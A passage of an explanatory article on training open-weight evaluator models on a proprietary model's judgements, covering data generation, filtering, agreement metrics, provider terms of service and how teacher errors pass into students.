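# Training open-weight evaluators on a proprietary model's judgements: how the data are generated and filtered, and what errors are inherited

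## What a distilled evaluator is and why people train one

An evaluator, also called a judge, is a language model that assesses another model's output. It receives a question, one or more answers and usually a criterion, and it returns a decision with reasons. Developers use evaluators to compare versions of a chatbot, rank competing models and produce scores for further training. Many strong evaluators are proprietary. A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google runs the model on its own servers and sells access through an API, which lets other programs send text to the model and receive text back. A distilled evaluator is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, that developers have trained on the judgements of a stronger and usually proprietary model. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Here the stronger model is the teacher and the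 open-weight model is the student.

Evaluators are used to grade open-ended text, which older automatic measures such as ROUGE and BLEU do badly because they count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) gives the example of a question asking how many albums a band would have had if it had released two more than its original two. The correct answer, "4", shares no words with the reference answer and gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.00, while an incomplete sentence that repeats the band's name gets 0.30. The paper's evaluator gave the first answer 10 points and the second 1. People would grade the two answers the same way, but they are slow and expensive when there are thousands of answers to grade.

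### An example record

The training data for a student consist of records. The one below is invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | A shop cuts the price of an $80 coat by 25%. A week later it raises the new price by 25%. What does the coat cost now? |
| Answer A | The coat costs $80. A 25% cut and a 25% rise are equal and opposite changes, so they cancel each other out and the price returns to exactly where it began. This is a handy rule whenever an increase follows a discount. |
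| Answer B | $75. The cut brings the price to $60, and 25% of $60 is $15. |
| Rubric | Is the final price right, and can the reader check the working? Score from 1 to 5. 5: right price, complete working. 3: right price, working missing or faulty. 1: wrong price. |
| Critique | Answer A treats both percentages as shares of the same amount. The rise applies to the reduced price of $60, so it adds $15 and not $20. The final price is wrong, however smoothly the explanation reads. Answer B shows both steps and reaches the right price. |
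| Verdict | Answer A: 1. Answer B: 5. Answer B is better. |

The input is the question, the two answers and the rubric, which is the written criterion, here with a description of what earns each score. The output is the critique, which is the written reasoning, and the verdict, which is the decision. In a distilled dataset, the teacher generates the output.

Some records also contain a reference answer for the evaluator to compare against. For the coat, it might be "$75, because the rise applies to $60". Builders can instead keep this answer out of the prompt and use it afterwards as a label to check the teacher's verdict. A label is a verdict, or information from which one can be derived, that comes from a source other than the teacher. A human preference for answer B would also be a label.

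The coat record is a pairwise comparison because the evaluator chooses between two answers to one question. Zhu and colleagues have the evaluator score both answers. The answer with the higher score wins, and equal scores make a tie. In pointwise grading, the evaluator sees and scores only one answer. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, consider this harder, because the evaluator has no second answer for comparison, but also more practical, because the user doesn't need to supply one.

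Two training methods are common. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the student's parameters so that, given the input, it is more likely to produce each successive word fragment of the teacher's critique and verdict. SFT needs only examples to imitate. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs two outputs for the same input, one chosen and one rejected. In the coat example, the chosen output might be the critique in the table, and the rejected one might be a critique that praises answer A for its clear explanation and declares it the winner. Training then raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one.

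To train a distilled evaluator, builders collect questions and have several models answer them. They put each question and its answers in a prompt, often with a rubric, and send it to the teacher, which returns a critique and a verdict. They then filter the results, for instance by discarding outputs with no readable verdict or with a verdict that contradicts a label, and train the student on what remains, by SFT, DPO or both. Finally, they test the student on records kept out of training and compare its verdicts with the teacher's, with people's, or with known correct answers. Some builders change the order. Kim and colleagues, for example, fixed the score first and had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, write an answer and a critique to fit it.

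### How to measure a match

Accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that match the labels. Agreement is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict, whether or not it is right. Suppose a teacher picks the known better answer in eight of ten pairs, so its accuracy is 80%. A student that gives the same verdict as the teacher on nine of those pairs has 90% agreement with it. The student's accuracy is 90% if the teacher was wrong on the remaining pair and 70% if the teacher was right. A student that copied every verdict would have 100% agreement but still only 80% accuracy.

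Such figures can be compared with random guessing, which averages 50% on both measures when there are two options and no ties, and with how often people agree with one another. Zhu and colleagues cite 82% as the highest agreement among humans on MT-Bench, a widely used set of multi-turn questions.

Pairwise verdicts can also depend on which answer comes first in the prompt. Consistent accuracy therefore counts a pair as correct only if the evaluator picks the better answer in both orders. If the better answer came first half the time, an evaluator that always chose the first answer would score 50% on ordinary accuracy and 0% on consistent accuracy.

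For pointwise scores, researchers often report the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relationship. In the example below, a person and two evaluators each scored the same four answers.

| | Person | Evaluator P | Evaluator Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Second answer | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Third answer | 4 | 3 | 5 |
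| Fourth answer | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Exact agreement with the person | | 0% | 50% |
| Pearson correlation with the person | | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The figure for Q comes from subtracting the mean score (3.5 for both the person and Q) from each score, multiplying the two differences for each answer, and adding the products, which gives 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 4. Dividing this by √(5 × 5), where each 5 is the sum of one judge's squared differences, gives 4/5, or 0.8.

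Evaluator P always scores exactly one point lower than the person, so its correlation with the person's scores is perfect even though the two never give the same score. The difference doesn't affect how P ranks the answers, but it matters a good deal if the pass mark is 4, because the person passes two answers and P passes one. Besides Pearson's coefficient, Kim and colleagues report Spearman's, which applies the same calculation to ranks instead of scores, and Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of answers the two judges put in the same order (five of the six possible pairs, for Q and the person).

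### Why builders wanted to replace the proprietary judge

Kim and colleagues wrote that using GPT-4 to evaluate four model variants in four sizes on 1,000 items could cost over $2,000. If that means sixteen models with 1,000 judgements each, the price was about 12 cents a judgement, which is a lot for a university group that wants to repeat the test after every change. Zhu and colleagues reported that their smallest student model judged 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight A100s, a type of data-centre processor.

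Prices per unit of text have fallen steeply since then, and by 2026 the cost of a single run of that size is no longer a serious obstacle for most organisations. Cost still matters to anyone who scores millions of outputs during training. It also depends on how much text each judgement uses, and newer proprietary models often generate a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models*, this reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments), which customers cannot see but pay for as output. A two-line verdict can therefore cost much more than its visible text suggests. In the page's example usage record, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning.

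The complaint about versions holds up better today. A provider can update a model whenever it chooses, after which the same prompt may yield different scores and nobody can reproduce earlier results. OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement allowed the company to update its services periodically and required it to notify customers if an update materially reduced functionality. An update that made a judge half a point stricter would probably not require notice, but it would make new scores inconsistent with earlier ones. Downloaded weights avoid this problem because they change only if their owner changes them.

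Kim and colleagues were concerned about closed-weight judges because outside researchers could not inspect or improve them, and because fair evaluation came to depend on a for-profit company. The first problem has, if anything, become more pressing now that providers also hide their models' reasoning. Distillation only partly removes the dependence on a company. Anyone can inspect the student model, but its standards still come from the company's model as it was when the builders collected the training data.

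Some organisations also hold data that they may not send to an outside server, such as medical notes, customers' calls or unpublished test questions. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues named data exposure as a drawback of API judges. Providers have since made firmer promises to paying customers. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company may not train models on what customers submit or receive. OpenAI makes a similar commitment unless the customer agrees otherwise, though its May 2025 agreement also bars customers from submitting protected health information without a separate healthcare addendum. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), Google does not use prompts from the paid service to improve its products, but it does use those from the free service in most countries, and human reviewers may read them. All these promises concern what happens to data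 after the provider receives them, so they don't help an organisation that may not send the data at all.

Privacy is still a motive for that reason. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the business-telephone company Dialpad, tested judges on tool calling, in which a model chooses a software function and fills in its arguments. Judges from Qwen3, an open-weight family of general-purpose models, agreed with proprietary judges more than 80% of the time when they had at least 8 billion parameters. The researchers present this as support for evaluation that preserves privacy.

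The same result also weakens the 2023 case for distilling an evaluator, though the reasons for running an open one have held up better. Kim and colleagues trained a student because even the largest open model in their first experiments, with 70 billion parameters, could not grade adequately against a custom rubric. If a much smaller general-purpose model now comes close to the proprietary judges, an organisation may get most of what it wants by downloading one and writing a good prompt. However, the result comes from tool calling, a narrow task with fairly definite right answers, so it may not apply to rubrics about tone or tact.

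### What providers restrict

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to build competing models with their services. How this applies to an evaluator is less clear.

OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), dated August of that year, predate the best-known distilled evaluators. The terms barred customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with the company's products, but made an exception for models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", provided that the customer did not distribute them or sell them to third parties. The May 2025 agreement keeps both the ban and the exception. (OpenAI has since revised the agreement, effective 1 January 2026, according to the copy held by ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in terms of service.) An evaluator that sorts answers into better and worse might count as a classifier, but publishing its weights is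 distribution, so the exception would not cover an open-weight evaluator. Its builders would then have to argue that a small judge does not compete with OpenAI, and the agreement does not define what counts as competing.

Anthropic's commercial terms bar customers from training competing AI models without its approval. Its help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives examples. Customers may train tools such as sentiment analysers and content categorisation systems, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text generation. The prohibited uses also include "Using Outputs as training targets for models". A student that learned only to output a score would resemble the permitted tools, whereas training one by SFT to write Claude's critiques would use outputs as training targets. The article does not mention evaluators, so a cautious builder would ask for written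 permission.

Google's API terms prohibit developing models that compete with its services and any attempt to extract or replicate the underlying models. Google's general terms are broader. They prohibit using AI-generated content from its services to develop machine learning models, and don't limit this to competing models.

Providers also limit what a teacher's output contains. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of its reasoning models and offers an optional summary instead. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that Google's models also typically summarise their reasoning for users, and describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal the full reasoning. A current proprietary teacher therefore writes its critique after reasoning that the builder cannot see. The critique may omit considerations that decided the verdict,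 and the student can train only on what the critique includes.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, was the first public complaint from a provider, with numbers, about a campaign that included grading. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's capabilities through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported the accusation the same day. Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek and listed rubric-based grading among their purposes. It said Claude had served as a reward model, meaning a model whose scores are used to train another model, but did not say how many of the exchanges were grading tasks. Anthropic also described distillation in general as a widely used and legitimate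 method, and objected to the false accounts and the breach of its terms.

An honest builder's traffic looks similar to a distillation attack. Anthropic lists high volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content of obvious value for training as signs of an attack. Collecting a dataset of judgements involves all three by design, and Kim and colleagues' 100,000 critiques are of the same order of magnitude as the DeepSeek figure. Google says its real-time defences can degrade a student model's performance, and Anthropic is developing safeguards that make outputs less useful for illicit distillation. Neither company describes what an affected response looks like, so a builder who sends 100,000 nearly identical grading prompts has another reason to check the critiques that come back.

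## Asking the teacher to judge existing answers

The most direct way to generate training data is to have the teacher judge existing answers from other models. The builder chooses the questions, the answering models and the prompt, but the teacher decides the verdict.

### Judging with hand-written criteria

Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, used this method to train Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter evaluator, with GPT-4 as the teacher. They first divided users' requests into 58 scenarios, including planning, code generation and fact checking, because a good summary and a good poem have few qualities in common. They then wrote criteria for each scenario by hand, 332 in all. Some criteria, such as accuracy and correct grammar, recur in many scenarios, while others are specific to the scenario, such as that a plan should be feasible and cover details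 like logistics and budget.

The questions and answers came from public preference datasets, in which each entry holds a question, two models' answers and a label that gives the preferred answer or a tie. Of the 3,436 pairs in the final training set, 2,801 came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put questions to two models and vote on the answers. To match questions with criteria, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to recognise each question's scenario, or kind of task. It was right on about 73% of test questions, so GPT-4 probably judged a fair number of answers by the criteria for the wrong kind of task.

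For pairs, Li and colleagues put the criteria in GPT-4's system message, which holds standing instructions, and the question and two answers in the user message. They told GPT-4 to name only the criteria on which the answers clearly differed, add any other factors that mattered for that question, and finish with a decision. They collected up to 100 pairs per scenario and discarded verdicts that contradicted the human choice. They left the criteria out of the student's input.

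In early trials, the same arrangement worked badly for single answers because GPT-4 kept so closely to the criteria that its assessments got worse. Li and colleagues therefore called GPT-4 three times for each of 960 answers. It wrote one critique with the criteria in its system message and one without them, and in the third call it merged the two and rated the answer from 1 to 10.

| Complaint about the plan | Critique without criteria | Critique with criteria | Merged critique |
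|---|---|---|---|
| Day five is missing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The journey from Paris to the Riviera uses up much of day four | Yes | No | Yes |
| There are too many major sights in one day | No | Yes | Yes |
| Activities have no times | No | Yes | Yes |
| The plan lacks creative or personal touches | No | Yes | Yes |
| There is no budget | No | Yes | Yes |

The critique without criteria is short and contains the one objection that requires some knowledge of French geography. The critique with criteria follows the planning list and covers more ground, but some of its complaints would fit almost any itinerary, such as the one about a budget, which the user never asked for. The merged critique rates the plan 5 and is more complete because it keeps every complaint, but the merging prompt did not tell GPT-4 to drop weak ones.

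For single answers, Li and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write only about shortcomings. This may be why only 34 of the 960 answers were rated 7 or higher. Auto-J seems to have inherited this tendency to find fault. In one of the paper's examples, it criticises advice on grilling salmon for lacking cooking times, although the answer gives five to seven minutes for one side and three to four for the other.

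### Rewriting critiques into other formats

*CritiqueLLM* (Ke, Wen et al., 2023) argued that evaluators trained on GPT-4's direct judgements write vague critiques, especially when they have no reference answer. In its method, Eval-Instruct, GPT-4 first writes critiques in the easiest format, grading one answer against a reference, and then rewrites them for the harder formats.

They used ChatGPT to expand a set of existing questions, mostly in Chinese, and collected answers from ten models. For each question they took GPT-4's answer, checked it by hand and corrected it where necessary. They call the result a pseudo-reference. GPT-4 then graded the answers against the pseudo-references, which produced about 12,100 training records. Two kinds of rewriting turn these into other formats:

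- **Pointwise to pairwise.** GPT-4 receives two answers with their separate critiques and writes a comparison. If the scores are far apart, it should follow them unless a critique contains an obvious error. If they are close, it may decide the other way, with reasons.
- **With reference to without.** GPT-4 removes all mention of the reference answer but may keep details that came from it. The reader should not notice that there was a reference. GPT-4 may change the score only if it finds a serious error.

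In the coat example, a critique written with a reference might be that answer A gives $80 but the reference gives $75. The rewritten critique would be that 25% of $60 is $15, so $80 must be wrong.

GPT-4 has to do both rewrites to produce a pairwise comparison without a reference, and it can do them in either order. Ke and colleagues ran both orders and kept a comparison only if the two verdicts matched, which removed 7.7% of the data.

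The rewriting gives the student more specific critiques to imitate, but it also hides where the specifics came from. A student can redo the sum for the coat, but it has no reference in which to check an obscure date. Training may therefore teach it to state such corrections whether or not it knows the fact.

Ke and colleagues tested variants of their student model on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark with human scores. For the pairwise agreement reported below, the student must give the right verdict with the two answers shown in both orders.

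| Training data | Pointwise correlation, with reference | Pointwise correlation, no reference | Pairwise agreement, with reference | Pairwise agreement, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.555 | 0.366 | 70.6% | 58.8% |
| Without the check that verdicts match | 0.566 | 0.361 | 66.1% | 57.4% |
| Without written explanations | 0.509 | 0.332 | 60.2% | 51.6% |

Training on verdicts alone made the student worse in every format. Li and colleagues found no such effect. Auto-J agreed with people on about 55% of pairs, and so did a version trained to give only the decision. The studies used different base models, languages and data, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

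The matching check filters only comparisons without a reference, yet the larger gain is in comparisons with one. The student may have applied what it learned from one format to the other, or the difference may be partly due to chance variation between training runs.

Ke and colleagues also trained a student on GPT-4's direct judgements and compared its critiques with those of the Eval-Instruct student. GPT-4 chose the better critique in 100 comparisons, and the researchers checked its choices by hand. The Eval-Instruct student's critiques were chosen more often. This supports their claim about vague critiques, but it doesn't show that direct prompting produces worse verdicts, because the test measured the quality of the critiques. Eval-Instruct also uses more tokens, since each rewriting prompt has to include the earlier critiques.

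### What to put in the prompt

Most papers on distilled evaluators describe one prompt and don't test alternatives. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) tested alternatives with two judges, GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B. The judges scored answers from BiGGen Bench, a set of varied tasks with detailed hand-written rubrics. The table shows how well the judges' scores correlated with people's.

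| Prompt includes | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Rubric only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Yamauchi and colleagues found that the rubric matters more than the reference answer, and that either one makes up for much of the loss of the other. The weaker judge depends more on both. Describing only the lowest and highest scores worked at least as well as describing all five, so a builder could skip writing the middle three descriptions.

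A reference answer can make the teacher's judgements worse if it is wrong or if the teacher treats it as the only good answer. The grading prompt in *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) includes a rule that an answer worse than the reference should get a lower score. This lets the teacher compare every answer to the same standard, but a mistake in the reference could affect the score of every answer to that question.

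Rubrics helped in these tests, which seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' experience that criteria worsened GPT-4's critiques of single answers. One likely reason is that BiGGen Bench has criteria specific to each question, whereas Li and colleagues used the same list for every request for a plan.

*Praetor* (Leng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared criteria written for each question with one set per type of task, while building a dataset of about 947,000 judgements in Chinese and English. Language models wrote the criteria, reference answers and critiques, with proprietary models guiding the work. Two models judged every answer. The team dropped cases where the two scores differed and, for each remaining case, kept one of the two critiques at random. When they replaced the question-specific criteria with the task-level ones, the student's average correlation on single answers fell from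 0.76 to 0.73 and its agreement on pairs fell from 65.7% to 63.4%. The question-specific criteria therefore helped slightly, but they require an extra model call for every question.

#### Critique before or after the verdict

Developers often have the judge write its critique before its score because they expect reasoning to improve the decision. Yamauchi and colleagues found that the benefit depended on the rest of the prompt. When the prompt included a rubric and a reference answer, reasoning first barely changed GPT-4o's correlation with human judgements (0.666, compared with 0.664 for a score alone). When it included neither, reasoning raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487.

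In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared giving the verdict before the critique with giving it afterwards. They used two open-weight judges, with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, to decide whether answers to medical and scientific questions met each criterion in a rubric. Putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, but also made the judges more likely to say a criterion was met. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. They measured accuracy as agreement with a vote among three stronger models.

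They also found that critiques supported the verdict more often when the verdict came first. This offers only limited reassurance, because a judge that has already given its verdict can write a justification to fit it. If a proprietary teacher reasons out of sight before it answers, the order of critique and verdict probably affects the verdict less, but it still determines which one the student learns to write first.

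#### One call or several

Yamauchi and colleagues got a correlation of 0.635 from GPT-4o when it always chose its most likely output, and 0.666 when they averaged five sampled scores. An average can show uncertainty between 4 and 5 by falling between them. But this is awkward for training data, because none of the five critiques was written for that in-between score. The builder has to keep a critique that doesn't quite match or pay for another call to write a new one.

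Zhang and colleagues compared judging each criterion in a separate call with judging the whole rubric in one call. Using one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It made the smaller judge more lenient, especially on early and middle criteria, but changed the larger judge much less. A strong proprietary teacher may therefore judge a whole rubric well in one call, but it would be sensible to test this on a small sample before buying 100,000 judgements.

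#### What changes with newer models

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten recent reasoning models as judges. In one task, each judge saw a difficult exam question, a model's answer and the true answer, and decided whether the model was right. Average accuracy was 96.5%. This figure is probably slightly too high, because the labels for 553 of the 600 items came from the judges' own near-unanimous verdicts, so a mistake that nearly all of them shared would count as correct.

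The wording of the prompt rarely changed the judge's accuracy, but it changed the kind of errors the judge made. With detailed prompts, the share of errors in which the judge accepted a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points. Switching models changed that share by up to 56.1 points. Students trained by equally accurate teachers could therefore differ in how lenient they are.

Prompt detail made more difference on a subjective task. When the judges rated the toxicity of sentences from 1 to 7, longer prompts with examples reduced the average gap between their ratings and human ratings from 0.21 to 0.12 points. For sentiment, where people agreed more, the prompt hardly mattered. A builder with limited time should probably focus on the rubrics that people interpret differently.

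### Which questions, and whose answers

The selection of questions matters as much as the prompt, because a student learns from the cases it sees. Li and colleagues' limit of 100 pairs per scenario kept common requests from crowding out the rest, but it could not add examples that the source datasets lacked. Twenty-one scenarios reached the limit, not counting the catch-all category, while simplifying code had one pair and summarising notes had two. Auto-J therefore had almost no training data for some of the 58 scenarios it nominally covers.

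The answers also need to vary in quality. If they are all good, the teacher has few mistakes to explain and the student rarely sees a low score. A student trained only on poor answers may never learn what deserves a high one. Ke and colleagues chose ten models of different ability for this reason. Leng and colleagues also used models of varying ability and balanced the verdicts afterwards, but they removed low-quality answers, which an evaluator has to be able to recognise.

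It also matters which models wrote the answers. If every pair contains one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model, the student could get nearly every training example right by learning to recognise the strong model's style. It would then fail when the strong model made a mistake. Ke and colleagues' data have a related weakness. GPT-4 was one of their ten answering models and also supplied the pseudo-references, so it may have graded some of its own answers against lightly corrected copies of them.

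*Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) used a much narrower mix. Llama 3 8B wrote five step-by-step solutions to each question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. GPT-4o then compared each solution with a prepared list of facts, judging whether the facts in the solution were correct and whether any necessary ones were missing. A second copy of Llama 3 8B learned to reproduce these judgements. In a pilot test, its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and omissions, was 96.3 out of 100 for judging correctness and 94.7 for detecting whether a necessary fact was present.

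This design is economical, and the list of facts makes the teacher's task easier. However, all the training solutions came from one small model, and Hwang and colleagues then applied their evaluation suite to thirteen models from several families. A student trained this way may be less reliable on solutions organised differently, so high scores on familiar solutions do not show that it works on the others.

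### When the teacher is wrong

The verdict comes from the teacher, so its mistakes enter the training data unless something removes them. If the teacher accepts the claim that a 25% cut and a 25% rise cancel each other out, it will write a fluent critique defending answer A. During SFT, the student trains on that record like any other and learns the false rule along with the confident tone.

The number of verdicts that people would dispute depends heavily on the teacher. *AgentAbstain* (2026) compares three judges with the majority view of human annotators on 277 responses from AI agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority on 97.1%, the open-weight GLM-5 on 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on 87.7%. At those rates, a dataset of 10,000 judgements would contain about 290, 580 or 1,230 disputed verdicts, respectively. A majority vote of the three judges reached 94.6%, which is worse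 than GPT-5.4 alone. The figures would differ on other tasks, but a cheaper teacher may make several times as many errors.

The errors also tend to cluster in certain kinds of question, and collecting more data of the same kind won't average them out. Ke and colleagues had ChatGPT revise its answers after reading critiques written without a reference answer. GPT-4's critiques raised the average score from 6.39 to 6.55 out of 10, but lowered the score for logical reasoning from 5.32 to 4.46. This drop doesn't directly measure GPT-4's mistakes, because ChatGPT may have misused some good advice. Critiques from Ke and colleagues' own student also lowered the scores for logic and mathematics, and the researchers found misleading comments on the reasoning when they read the failures.

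Builders can catch some of these errors with labels, but only if the labels fit the task. Li and colleagues had human labels showing which answer in each pair people preferred, but these didn't show what rating either answer deserved, so they offered no direct check on the 960 single-answer ratings.

Another safeguard is to read a sample by hand. Leng and colleagues had people review 100 of their critiques and verdicts, and the reviewers rated their quality 2.76 out of 3 on average. A review of that size can reveal a broken prompt, but a slight preference for longer answers across 947,000 records would be very hard to detect. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that their data may contain biases from the models that generated them, and that they have no good way to find these biases because they don't know which ones to look for.

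## Fixing the verdict first and asking the teacher to justify it

A builder can also choose the verdict before calling the teacher, which then writes a critique to support it and sometimes writes the answer as well. In the coat example, the builder would ask for an answer that deserves 2 out of 5 and an explanation of why it deserves that score. This makes it easy to get answers of every quality, but the resulting data contain the teacher's reasons for verdicts it received, not its independent judgements.

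### The Feedback Collection

Kim and colleagues used this method to build the Feedback Collection, the training data for their Prometheus evaluator. They wrote 50 rubrics by hand, and GPT-4 wrote the rest of the data in stages.

| GPT-4 receives | GPT-4 writes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the hand-written rubrics | A new rubric, then a paraphrase of it | 1,000 rubrics |
| One rubric | A question that suits it, and a reference answer worth 5 | 20,000 questions |
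| The question, rubric and reference answer, with a target score | An answer that should earn the target score, and a critique | 100,000 answers |

The criteria were meant to be ones that people in different settings or industries might find practical, such as whether a message is formal enough to send to one's boss. Such a criterion makes no sense for a maths problem, so GPT-4 wrote 20 new questions for each rubric. It then wrote five answers to each question, one for each score from 1 to 5, in separate calls. The answer written to score 5 differs from the reference answer, which the student sees as part of its input. Every critique had to end by stating the assigned score.

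Kim and colleagues controlled the frequency of each score and the length of the answers, which a student might otherwise exploit. There are exactly 20,000 records at each score, because a student trained mostly on 4s could do well by guessing 4. To control length, they counted the sentences in the reference answer and told GPT-4 to use the same number in every other answer to that question. Most answers came out at around 200 tokens whatever their score. Without this rule, GPT-4 might have written long good answers and short bad ones, and the student could have learned to reward length. The rule works badly for rubrics about brevity, because an answer that should fail for being too long still has as many sentences as the reference.

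In early experiments, Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4 to generate all the parts of a record in one call. The answers and critiques were much the same at every score, so a student model would have been trained on nearly identical answers with different scores. Quality improved when they used one call for the question and reference answer and another for each answer and its critique. This also cost less than generating each part separately.

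### From five scores to ten pairs

*Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) reused these answers to make pairwise comparisons. Five answers to one question form ten pairs, so 20,000 questions give 200,000 pairs. The answer with the higher assigned score wins, so GPT-4 doesn't pick the winner and writes only the text that compares the two answers. In the resulting dataset, the Preference Collection, answers A and B each win half the time. The team trained one model on each collection and merged the two models' weights.

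The invented answers below show how this works for the coat question. In this example, a score of 2 means a wrong price with some correct working, and a 4 means the right price with a gap in the working. Each answer has two sentences, as the length rule requires.

| Assigned score | Answer | Pairs it wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The two changes cancel out. The coat costs $80. | None |
| 2 | The cut brings the price to $60. The rise adds $20, so the coat costs $80. | Against 1 |
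| 3 | The rise adds less than the cut took off. The coat costs $75. | Against 1 and 2 |
| 4 | The cut brings the price to $60. The rise then brings it to $75. | Against 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | The cut takes off $20, which leaves $60. The rise adds 25% of $60, or $15, which makes $75. | Against 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

In the pair with scores 2 and 3, answer B has the higher score. GPT-4 receives both answers, the criterion and the reference answer, and has to explain why B is better. It might write: "Both answers account for the two price changes. Answer A shows its steps but takes 25% of the original price, so its total is wrong. Answer B omits the calculation but reaches the right price. Answer B is better."

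*Prometheus 2* instructed GPT-4 to give its reasoning first and end with the verdict. It also told GPT-4 not to mention the reference answer, but to write as if it already knew what that answer contained. The text therefore reads as if GPT-4 reached the verdict through its reasoning, although the builders had fixed the verdict beforehand.

The pairwise records keep the criterion but leave out the descriptions of the five scores. For this pair, the student would see only that the price should be right and that the reader should be able to check the working. Answer A does better on one of these and answer B on the other, so a reasonable judge could choose either. The Preference Collection also has no ties, because no two answers to a question have the same assigned score.

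Five annotators with a background in language processing checked 200 of the comparisons, each from a different question. They found that 99.5% were consistent with the verdict and 98.5% suited the criterion. In 88% of cases they preferred the new comparison to the two original critiques placed one after the other. GPT-4 evidently followed its instructions well, but nobody asked the annotators whether the verdicts were right, so the check provides little evidence of whether the student is learning to judge correctly.

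### What the method gains

Balanced data are hard to get from real answers. For a comparison, Kim and colleagues trained another student on FLASK, a dataset of answers from 15 models with 12 broad criteria. FLASK's scores were so skewed towards 5 that taking equal numbers of each score left only 30,000 records from a pool of 67,500 answers. With verdict-first generation, a builder can ask the teacher for as many 1s as 5s.

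The large number of rubrics seems to help too. The student trained on the Feedback Collection matched GPT-4's scores more closely than the student trained on FLASK data on two sets of general questions, though the FLASK student did better on FLASK's own test questions. The two training sets also differed in size and in who wrote the answers, so the rubrics may not explain the whole difference. A builder who needs an evaluator for one fixed task may do better by training it on real answers to that task.

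The third advantage is that the method needs no human labels. Li and colleagues depended on existing votes, which left some scenarios with almost no examples. A builder who fixes the verdict first can generate as many examples for those scenarios as the budget allows, and can also cover criteria on which nobody has collected votes. But the examples help only if the answers deserve their assigned scores.

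### Do the answers deserve their scores?

When asked to write an answer worth exactly a 2, GPT-4 may write one that deserves a different score. Kim and colleagues built a test set in the same way as the training data and had the same version of GPT-4 grade the answers without knowing the assigned scores. The Pearson correlation between its grades and the assigned scores was 0.74.

Some of the mismatch arises because GPT-4 doesn't always give the same answer the same score twice. But when it repeatedly graded real models' answers on three other benchmarks, its scores correlated with its earlier ones at between 0.84 and 0.95. The assigned scores are also spread evenly from 1 to 5, which should make a high correlation easier to reach. A fair number of answers therefore probably miss their target. The correlation can't show how many, or whether they tend to be better or worse than intended.

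A second check comes from 2,000 test pairs built like the Preference Collection. Kim and colleagues' *Prometheus 2* reports that a later version of GPT-4 agreed with 85.5% of the verdicts, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus with about 90%. If GPT-4 agreed equally often on the 200,000 training pairs, it would reject about 29,000 of their verdicts. Some of those rejections would be GPT-4's mistakes. Most would probably involve pairs with neighbouring scores, such as 2 and 3, which make up four of the ten pairs for each question. If all of them did, GPT-4 would reject 36% of the verdicts on those pairs.

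Small errors do less damage to pairs than to scores. Suppose the answer written to score 2 really deserves a 3. One of the five scored records for that question is then wrong, but only one of the ten pairs is, because the comparison with the answer scored 3 should be a tie. The answer still beats the one scored 1 and loses to those scored 4 and 5.

The trained student's scores correlated with the assigned scores at 0.86, higher than GPT-4's did. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the student's training on the same kind of data. The student had learned to recognise what GPT-4 writes when told to aim for a 2, which is not quite the same as recognising a response that deserves a 2.

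### Deliberate flaws and natural mistakes

GPT-4 wrote the Feedback Collection's answers at every score, so the student can't get the verdict right by recognising a stronger model's work. But the student is never trained on the mistakes that weaker models make unintentionally. A model asked to write a poor answer is given the rubric and a good answer, so it will tend to put the flaw in exactly the quality that the rubric describes.

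Two examples in the Prometheus paper show the difference. In the first, GPT-4 explained photosynthesis to a middle school student, and the rubric was whether a non-expert could understand the answer. The answer contained chemical formulas and terms such as "chloroplasts". GPT-4 and the student evaluator both criticised the vocabulary and gave the answer a 3.

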